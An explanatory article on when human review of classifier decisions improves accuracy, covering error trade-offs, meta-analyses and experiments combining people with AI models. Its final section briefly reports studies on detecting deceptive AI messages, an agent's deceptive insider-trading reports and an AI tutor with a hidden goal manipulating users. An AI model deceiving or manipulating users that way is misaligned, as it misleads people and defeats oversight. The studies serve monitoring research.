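# Human review of automated detection: when combining people with classifiers improves accuracy

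## How people and classifiers are combined, and how to tell whether it helps

Human review of automated detection pairs a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, with a reviewer, a person who advises on, checks or makes the decision. Any arrangement in which both affect the final decision is a combined system. Banks use classifiers to look for fraudulent payments, mail providers to look for spam, and hospitals to look for tumours on scans. The volumes can be very large. Online platforms in the EU must report their content moderation decisions to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 it showed about 3.8 billion decisions for the previous six months. Machines alone made 43% of them, and a person had at least some part in the rest, more than two billion.

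The usual argument for combining people with classifiers is that they make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. It takes evidence to tell whether the combination is more accurate than the better of the two alone, and a surprising number of studies don't provide it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers score an item before classifying it. The score is often a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the item belongs to the class being sought. Someone picks a threshold, and the program flags everything above it. In Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

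A false positive, or false alarm, is an item flagged by mistake, and a false negative, or miss, is an item that should have been flagged but wasn't. Raising the threshold reduces both correct and mistaken flags, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Unless the scores separate the two classes perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind does.

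In early 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried to make fewer moderation mistakes, at the risk of missing more harmful content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one to two of every ten actions against content in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within about a quarter. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Because Meta made several changes at once, the separate effects of human review and higher thresholds cannot be determined from these figures.

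Those prevalence figures also give a rough idea of the base rate, the share of all items that belong to the class being sought. The base rate in detection work is often tiny, which makes accuracy alone a poor measure. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Two better measures are recall, the share of true targets that the system catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are true targets.

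An error rate depends heavily on its denominator. Social Media Today quotes Meta as reporting that, in the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to one Instagram removal in eight was a mistake. The first figure gives the errors as a share of all content, while precision reflects the same errors as a share of removals. By the end of June 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% and 92%. None of these figures measures recall, and a platform that removed only the most flagrant posts could have excellent precision while missing most violations.

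### The arrangements in use

In the arrangement that researchers have studied most, a person makes the final decision after seeing the algorithm's input. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and more than 95% of the systems worked this way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) identifies this order as the design's weak point, because the person has to tell good advice from bad. Some studies change the order by asking for the person's answer first. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis without help, saw the machine's, and then gave a final diagnosis.

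Giving reviewers a classifier's advice saves little labour, since a person still has to look at every case. When there are too many cases for people to review, an organisation can let the classifier decide the clear ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a way to do this with two thresholds. The system labels cases below the lower threshold negative and those above the upper one positive, and sends the review band between them to people. The intended uses include fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation. The calculations are for a reviewer who never errs, which favours the method, because a fallible reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

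A simpler division of labour is for people to check only what the classifier flags. They confirm or dismiss each flag, and everything else passes without review. Series testing in medicine works the same way. Only patients who test positive take a second test, and doctors count them as ill only if both tests are positive. Platforms can also remove items from the review queue automatically. Meta uses large language models to do this when the models predict with high confidence that an item breaks no rule.

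The person and the classifier can also judge each item separately, without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule then combines their verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* tests a version in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the classifier disagree. Simpler rules, which need no second person, flag an item only if both say yes, or flag it if either does. Campagner and colleagues point out that the base rate matters to this choice. They note that requiring both can outperform the person alone when the target is rare, because it reduces false alarms, while accepting either can outperform the classifier alone when the target is common.

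Finally, people can hear appeals. The first decision takes effect at once, and a person reviews it only if somebody complains. The EU's Digital Services Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide such complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Complaints tend to come from people whose posts have been removed, so appeals correct false alarms better than misses.

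### Augmentation and synergy

Does any of this help? Vaccaro and colleagues split the question in two. Augmentation means that the combined system does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the classifier alone. Campagner and colleagues give the same idea in symbols. Let X be the truth about a case, H the person's verdict, A the algorithm's and F the final decision. Augmentation is then

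Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy requires, in addition,

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

A study that compares the human-classifier pair only with unaided people can show that the pair is more accurate than people alone, but not whether it is more accurate than the classifier alone. Suppose people working alone are right 55% of the time and the classifier 73%. A reviewer who copies all the classifier's answers will also be right 73% of the time. The study would report a gain of 18 percentage points from "human-AI collaboration", even though the reviewer contributed nothing.

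The 55% and the 73% come from a real experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe. With the machine's advice, participants reached 69%. That is 14 points better than unaided people but 4 points worse than always following the machine, so participants lowered accuracy on balance when they departed from its advice. The same researchers used the same design with photographs of birds. People alone scored 81%, the machine 73% and the pair 90%, which is synergy because the pair beat both. A comparison with unaided people alone would make the hotel reviews look like the greater success, with a gain of 14 points against 9 for the birds.

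Clinical data show the same problem. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings from two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without a model's help. In all six settings studied, assisted clinicians scored better than unaided clinicians but worse than the model alone. In two of the X-ray settings, the gain over unaided clinicians was too small to distinguish from chance, and results from reader studies may not hold in hospitals. Still, a hospital that compared only assisted and unaided clinicians would have seen higher scores with assistance in all six settings, without learning that the model alone did better.

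Most research leaves the machine-only comparison out. When the same team updated its review for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes, of which only 171 came with a test of the AI alone. (On average, the pairs in that smaller group did worse than the better of their two members.)

Augmentation is still sometimes the right thing to measure. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as EU law does for complaints, the practical question is whether the tool helps the person. But showing that the reviewer improves detection requires comparing the results with those of the machine alone.

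### A worked example: 10,000 posts

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules, a base rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495, or 5%, of the 9,900 posts that follow the rules. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 15% and its recall is 90%.

A hypothetical reviewer then checks only the flagged posts, recognising 80% of violations and wrongly condemning 10% of innocent posts. The reviewer confirms 0.8 × 90 = 72 of the 90 real violations in the queue and condemns 0.1 × 495, or about 50, of the 495 innocent posts. Precision rises to 72 out of roughly 122, or about 59%, but recall falls to 72%.

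| Arrangement | Posts a person reads | Violations caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 90 | 495 | 90% | 15% |
| Reviewer alone | 10,000 | 80 | 990 | 80% | 7% |
| Reviewer checks the flags | 585 | 72 | about 50 | 72% | 59% |
| All flags stand, reviewer reads the rest | 9,415 | 98 | about 1,436 | 98% | 6% |

The reviewer never sees the ten violations that the classifier missed, so even a perfect reviewer would leave recall at 90%, and a fallible one can only lower it. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, prove the general rule for medical tests that when a positive result requires both tests to be positive, the combined recall never exceeds that of either test. To recover the classifier's misses, someone has to read what it did not flag. In the last row of the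 table, the reviewer does this and finds eight of the ten missing violations, but it takes 9,415 readings and adds about 940 false alarms.

When the reviewer checks the classifier's flags, the pair gets 99.2% of decisions right, compared with 95% for the classifier alone and 90% for the reviewer alone. By plain accuracy, this meets the definition of synergy. But a program that flagged nothing would score 99.0%, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly any organisation does.

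It is more useful to weigh the errors by how much harm each does. Adding the reviewer removes about 445 false alarms and loses 18 catches, or about 25 false alarms removed for each catch lost. Review is therefore worthwhile unless one miss does more harm than about 25 false alarms. A mail provider would probably let one more spam message through to save 25 legitimate emails. With credible threats of violence, a miss could easily be worse than 25 false alarms, and then the platform does better to act on every flag. If reading a post is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, counting the reviewer's 585 readings lowers the break-even point from about 25 to between 21 and 22.

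The comparison should also include the same classifier with a stricter threshold. If the threshold is raised until the classifier catches only 72 violations, its false alarms will drop too. If they drop below 50, the reviewer has added nothing that changing the threshold would not have achieved. How far they drop depends on how well the scores separate violations from non-violations, which can't be determined from the numbers above.

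The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer and the classifier err independently. This means that, among real violations, the reviewer is no more likely to recognise one that the classifier caught than one that it missed, and the same goes for mistakes on innocent posts. In practice, a blatant violation is probably easy for both to recognise. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how such dependence raises a second test's recall among the first test's positives and lowers it among the negatives. Böttcher and colleagues measured this dependence in nine antibody tests. In samples from infected people, two tests were both positive about 40% more often, on average, than they would have been if the tests were independent.

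Böttcher and colleagues also give limits that hold however the reviewer's errors depend on the classifier's. For the 10,000 posts, the pair would catch between 70 and 80 violations and raise between 0 and 495 false alarms. If the reviewer rejects all the classifier's false alarms and confirms 80 violations, review is worthwhile until a miss is nearly 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the reviewer wrongly confirms every innocent post the classifier flagged, review removes no false alarms and loses at least ten catches, so it is never worthwhile. In both cases, the reviewer misjudges 20% of violations and 10% of innocent posts.

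## What experiments show on average

Rules that put a person in charge of an automated system usually assume that the person will catch the system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act makes this assumption about what it calls high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular case. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer must catch. Its strictest provision requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face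 recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

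### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that such policies ask people to do something that studies show they do badly. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful". Green also surveyed the research and found that people struggle to tell an algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones, and that they usually make the result worse when they depart from its advice. Police in London, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

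The way agencies use algorithms also gives reason to doubt human review. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one, because the reviewer has to judge the quality of a prediction that may be impossible to interpret.

Human review can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. People refused a benefit by a machine may not know how it reached the decision or how to challenge it, and an accountable official gives them someone to argue with. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people the right to request human intervention after an automated decision. Green describes this due-process argument and raises two objections. First, appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain.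 Second, the wrong person can be held accountable. After face recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These objections are strong against appeal as the only safeguard but weaker against having appeals at all, since a slow and little-used remedy can be improved. The due-process case for appeals doesn't require reviewers to be more accurate than the machine, so it isn't evidence that they are. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, which makes controlled comparisons of people, machines and human-machine pairs important.

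### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists were comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such studies, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

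Most of these studies compared people with formulas rather than combining the two. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) also discusses what happens when clinicians see the formula's answer and can depart from it. In one study of brain damage, the clinicians improved but still did worse than the formula alone (augmentation without synergy).

### The 2024 meta-analysis

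The most comprehensive test of combined systems is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each paper had to describe an original experiment, in English, and report scores for people alone, the machine alone and the two together. It also needed enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions or used several measures of performance, so the analysis uses 370 effect sizes.

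The measure of effect is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in units of their spread:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ is the combined system's average score, M₂ is the average score of whatever it is compared with, SD is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by SD lets researchers pool studies that measured accuracy with studies that measured error or quality, but they cannot convert g back into misses and false alarms.

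Besides synergy and augmentation, the review reports how human-machine combinations compare with the machine alone. This is the relevant comparison for an organisation that already runs a classifier and is considering adding a human reviewer.

| Combined system compared with | All 370 effect sizes | Machine stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
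| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The machine alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

On average, a person and a machine together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so it is probably real but could be very small. The average gain over the machine alone, 0.30, could be zero. That average combines very large gains when the machine was weaker than the person with losses when it was stronger.

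Synergy was common, with the pair beating both the person and the machine working alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy. However, detection usually calls for a yes-or-no answer, and the average effect on tasks with such answers was −0.53, clearly worse than the overall figure. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, so part of that loss may reflect how often the machine was the stronger party in those experiments.

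Several factors that designers care about made no significant difference to synergy. Systems that explained the machine's answer averaged −0.25, against −0.21 for those that did not. Systems that displayed the machine's confidence had a smaller average loss than those that did not (−0.12 against −0.29), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23.

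### Does the stronger party know when to defer?

Whether the person or the machine is more accurate matters so much because the person nearly always made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. In their hotel review example, people were less accurate than the machine, and the pair's 69% accuracy fell short of the machine's. People were more accurate than the machine at classifying bird photographs, and the pair's 90% beat both.

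Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers for *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, about 25 for each condition of each task. Each participant judged 30 items. The classifier was simulated, with its errors planted in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73%. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Some participants saw only its answers, while others also saw a warning on the ten difficult items that gave its accuracy on items of that type.

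The 69% and the 90% appear to come from participants who saw the warnings. In both tasks, only these participants did significantly better than unaided people. Participants who saw the bird predictions without warnings did worse than unaided people on one of the difficult groups, two species of woodpecker. People as a group were better than the machine at birds, but they still deferred to it where it was usually wrong. The experimenters' warnings seem to account for much of people's success in deciding when to defer.

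The participants who judged hotel reviews had the same kind of help but made poor use of it. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of a machine that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. A participant with no skill at judging hotel reviews could have followed the machine on ordinary reviews, reversed it on every review with a warning, and got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. Weakness at the task therefore can't fully explain why the participants got 69%. Perhaps they didn't see that they could use a warning this way, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings left them unsure whether to overrule the machine.

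A third task involved satellite images. Unaided people were right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for the machine, but its help did not significantly improve their accuracy. Outperforming the machine therefore did not guarantee synergy. Cabrera and colleagues think participants noticed the machine's errors without being warned about them. If so, they knew when to trust it, as the explanation predicts, but had little room to improve.

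Nor does the overall pattern require stronger reviewers to be better at deferring. Suppose that one party is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 70%, with independent errors. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the stronger in 24% and only the weaker in 14%. Whenever the reviewer disagrees with the machine, suppose the reviewer keeps the original answer 80% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. If the reviewer is the stronger party, the pair is right in

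56 + (0.8 × 24) + (0.4 × 14) = 80.8% of cases,

slightly better than either alone. If the reviewer is the weaker party, the pair is right in

56 + (0.8 × 14) + (0.4 × 24) = 76.8% of cases,

which is worse than the machine's 80%. The reviewer is equally good at telling when to defer in both cases. All that has changed is whose answer the reviewer is reluctant to give up.

The meta-analysis cannot tell these explanations apart, because it pools average scores and not individual decisions. Its figures also show that people gained more from a stronger machine (0.74) than from a weaker one (0.40). Advice from a strong machine helped them a great deal, but they had to beat a much higher score to achieve synergy. Where people are the stronger party, beating the better of the two and beating people alone are the same comparison. (The table gives 0.46 and 0.40 because of how the regressions handle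 variance. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those cases on their own, both figures were 0.39.)

Clinical data suggest that the size of the machine's advantage also matters. In their seven studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which clinicians are less likely to correct the machine's errors when its advantage is large. This fits the large losses where the machine was stronger, but here the explanation is that people intervene less, not that they choose badly when to intervene.

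### How far the averages apply

The most serious limit is how much the results vary, which makes the average of −0.23 a poor forecast for any particular fraud team or hospital. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes went beyond sampling error (the I² statistic). The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If those effects followed a bell curve, about 42% of settings would show some synergy, close to the 44% found in the accuracy tasks.

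The experiments also differ from real review work. About 44% of the effect sizes came from studies of online crowdworkers, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers chose to test may not represent those in use. The machines date from mid-2023 or earlier, and in nearly all the experiments the person made the final decision. Publication bias probably didn't cause the loss, since tests found no sign of it in the synergy results. They did find signs of it in the augmentation results, so the 0.64 gain over people alone may be too high.

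A typical participant also had little chance to learn how far to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

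A lack of feedback may also explain why explanations seemed useless. Synergy averaged −0.31 where participants saw explanations without feedback and 0.30 where they had both, though the second average rests on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the machine was right. That is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. The result is a reason for caution about concluding that explanations never help, but organisations whose reviewers rarely learn the true answer have less reason to expect explanations to help them.

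A referee who reviewed an earlier version of the meta-analysis, based on 25 papers, objected to judging human-machine pairs by average performance at all (Nature Human Behaviour, *Peer Review Information*). The referee argued that people supervise machines in high-stakes work to guard against rare errors, and that average scores don't capture this benefit. The version the journal published reflects part of this objection and recommends measures that weight errors by their severity.

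The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch the rare errors. Experiments with 30 cases per person can hardly test this. If a machine makes a disastrous error once in a thousand cases, about 97% of participants will never see one. Researchers would have to plant such errors or follow reviewers through thousands of cases. Until someone does this for a given system, the claim that its reviewers protect against rare disasters is an assumption, much like the one in Article 14.

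### Later reviews

Later reviews mostly agree with the 2024 result. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI pairs outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, appears more favourable because most of the studies reported benefits. However, they defined effectiveness inconsistently, and the number reporting benefits doesn't show how many pairs beat the AI alone.

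The largest update is *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro and colleagues turned to generative AI. Almost none of its 420 papers appeared in the earlier review. People and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the data. A model from a different developer checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

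The update is good evidence that the pattern was not limited to older systems. It is less direct evidence about detection, because it excluded simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, which the 2024 review had included. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this association as something to test in future experiments, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

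People gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were, and it outperformed them mainly in decision tasks. If AI overtakes people at more of these tasks, studies that compare human-AI pairs only with people working alone could report larger gains even as the case for keeping a human reviewer weakens.

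## How far human and machine errors differ

A reviewer who is less accurate than a classifier can still improve its results. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%. If the reviewer is right on half of the classifier's errors, and someone can identify those cases and use the reviewer's answer only there, the pair will be right 95% of the time. If the reviewer is wrong wherever the classifier is wrong, choosing between their answers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The reviewer's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the possible gain depends on how often the reviewer is right when the classifier is wrong.

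### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that measure how far human and machine errors differ. As before, X is the truth, H is the person's verdict and A is the machine's.

Opportunity: Ω = Pr(H = X, A ≠ X)

Risk: R = Pr(H ≠ X, A = X)

The opportunity is the share of items on which switching from the machine's answer to the person's would correct an error. The risk is the share on which switching would introduce one. A perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer if either party has it, would reach a ceiling of

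O = Pr(A = X) + Ω = Pr(H = X) + R.

Both sums count every item on which at least one party is right. Subtracting the better party's accuracy from either sum leaves the smaller of Ω and R, which is the most that choosing between the two answers can add. If the machine is more accurate, this maximum is the opportunity.

To measure these quantities, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, others asked whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task, and others tested factual or cultural knowledge. The human answer for each item was the most common one among three raters who had no help. The table compares this answer with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic.

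| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were right where the model was wrong in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity), and wrong where it was right in 15.5% (the risk). At least one of the two was right in 78.0% of cases, which is the ceiling on accuracy for any method that chooses between their answers. People were slightly less accurate than the model overall, but they were right on about 37% of its errors.

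If the errors were independent, people would be right on 62.5% of the model's errors, the same as their accuracy on all items. Both would then be wrong on 13.0% of items, and the ceiling would be 87%. They were actually both wrong on 22.0% of items, so the opportunity, the risk and the ceiling are each 9 points lower than under independence.

A high ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right on about half of the model's errors, and someone who always contradicted the model would raise the ceiling to 100%. Neither would know anything about the questions, and only a person who already knew the answers could tell when to choose their answer over the model's. About half of the items in this study had two possible answers, so some of the 12.7% is probably luck. On the deception questions, people and Sonnet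 were each right about 47% of the time, and their ceiling was 61.5%, compared with the 75% expected from two people tossing coins.

### Different knowledge or a different threshold?

Some of the differences are too lopsided to be due to chance. On one group of household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were more likely to refuse any task, so they caught more dangers but raised more false alarms. On reports from an AI agent that had received insider trading tips, Sonnet was more likely than people to flag deception. It wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people cleared, and it caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

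Part of this opportunity may therefore come from people and the model using different thresholds. If so, an organisation could capture some of it by adjusting the model's threshold, without hiring anyone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters read conversations in which an AI tutor might be pursuing a hidden goal. When people were right and the model was wrong, the tutor was typically manipulating the user socially, for instance by steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. When the model was right and people were wrong, the threat was technical, such as a suspicious link presented as a learning resource. The numbers are small, but people and the model seem to recognise different kinds of threat here, which a difference in threshold can't easily explain.

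### How much correlation a pair can bear

Opportunity and risk describe a choice between two answers. A formula can also combine the two parties' confidence in every possible answer, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when this pays. In their model, each party gives every label a score made up of signal and noise. Let d_H and d_M be the strength of the person's and the machine's signals relative to the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores once the true label is fixed. The best possible combination then does as well as a single party with signal strength

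r_HM = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)].

For two equally good machines whose scores have correlation ρ_MM, this simplifies to r_MM = d_M √[2 / (1 + ρ_MM)], and the formula for two equally good people has the same form. The mixed pair beats both two people and two machines exactly when r_HM is larger than both r_HH and r_MM.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five neural networks sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. Leaving aside people with almost no signal, the formula implies that with correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, a person needs about 79% of the machine's signal strength to help it more than a second machine would. If people's scores were uncorrelated with the machine's, about 42% would be enough.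 In the experiment too, human-machine pairs did best only when the difference in accuracy was within a fairly narrow range.

Improving on a single machine is easier than beating two. Some algebra on the same formula gives

r_HM² − d_M² = (d_H − ρ d_M)² / (1 − ρ²),

which is never negative. In theory, then, a weaker person can't harm the best combination, and adds nothing only when d_H equals ρ d_M. If the person has 80% of the machine's signal strength, a correlation of 0.4 makes the pair's signal about 9% stronger than the machine's. A correlation of 0.7 cuts that gain to 1%.

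This result is much more favorable than the experimental averages because the formula gives each party's answers the right weight. People in the photograph study never saw the machine's answers, and a program combined the two sets. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision has to judge the weights case by case.

### Attempts to collect the gain

Shi and colleagues first tried to turn their 12.7 points of opportunity into accuracy by helping the raters. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

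| | People unaided | Sonnet's three candidates | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people were two percentage points more accurate overall, but they corrected far fewer of its errors, so the opportunity fell from 13.2% of items to about 8%. This made the raters less useful to an organisation that already has Gemini's answers.

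It is unclear from the records whether Shi and colleagues assigned raters to conditions at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the fall in accuracy. The models that helped raters lacked web search, while the versions used for comparison had it on two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. Still, accuracy fell on the items each model got wrong and rose on those it got right, as expected if people were copying the model. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, which worked better in a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

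The other approach was to leave the answers unchanged and choose between them by rule, such as taking the more confident party's answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single party. Results were slightly better when all the test questions counted equally, with the best rules for Sonnet and unaided people gaining just under one point over Sonnet, out of about 12 available.

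The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Discrimination, a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is often measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5. Discrimination was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the human raters. Because these signals were weak, one rule chose Gemini every time and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

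Xu and colleagues had less room to improve accuracy by combining people with a model. They assembled 1,886 items and dropped 300 from the combining tests because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got nearly all of them right. On the 952 items kept for testing, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items (the opportunity), which with those accuracies implies that the reverse was true on about 28% (the risk). When only one was right, it was therefore the model about three times out of four. The best rule, which kept the model's answer on nearly every item, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points or about four items, far too small to distinguish from chance.

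They also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the later study, people didn't get worse on the items the model got wrong, but they were right on only 19% of those items without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

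Xu and colleagues had hoped that the kind of question would be a better guide than confidence to whether a person or the machine should answer. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving a language model instructions based on patterns in earlier disagreements, such as people's skill at spotting social manipulation, and having it choose who answered. On average, this approach scored 1.1 points below the machine alone, a difference that could again be due to chance.

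### Would experts and ordinary cases give different results?

Both studies used online crowdworkers with no particular expertise in the tasks. The studies also usually combined three people's answers into one, and a single reviewer would do worse. In Xu and colleagues' data, individuals were right 43.5% of the time, more than six percentage points below the majority vote.

The choice of items matters at least as much. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected some where models scored about 96%. A model that is right 96% of the time leaves an opportunity of at most 4%, so their 12.7% applies to tasks that are hard for models, not to detection work in general. Xu and colleagues looked for items on which AI clearly outperforms ordinary people, so people may be stronger partners on other items than those results suggest. Shi and colleagues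 also required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate, which still allows some errors, and an incorrect key can make a person's mistake look like a correction.

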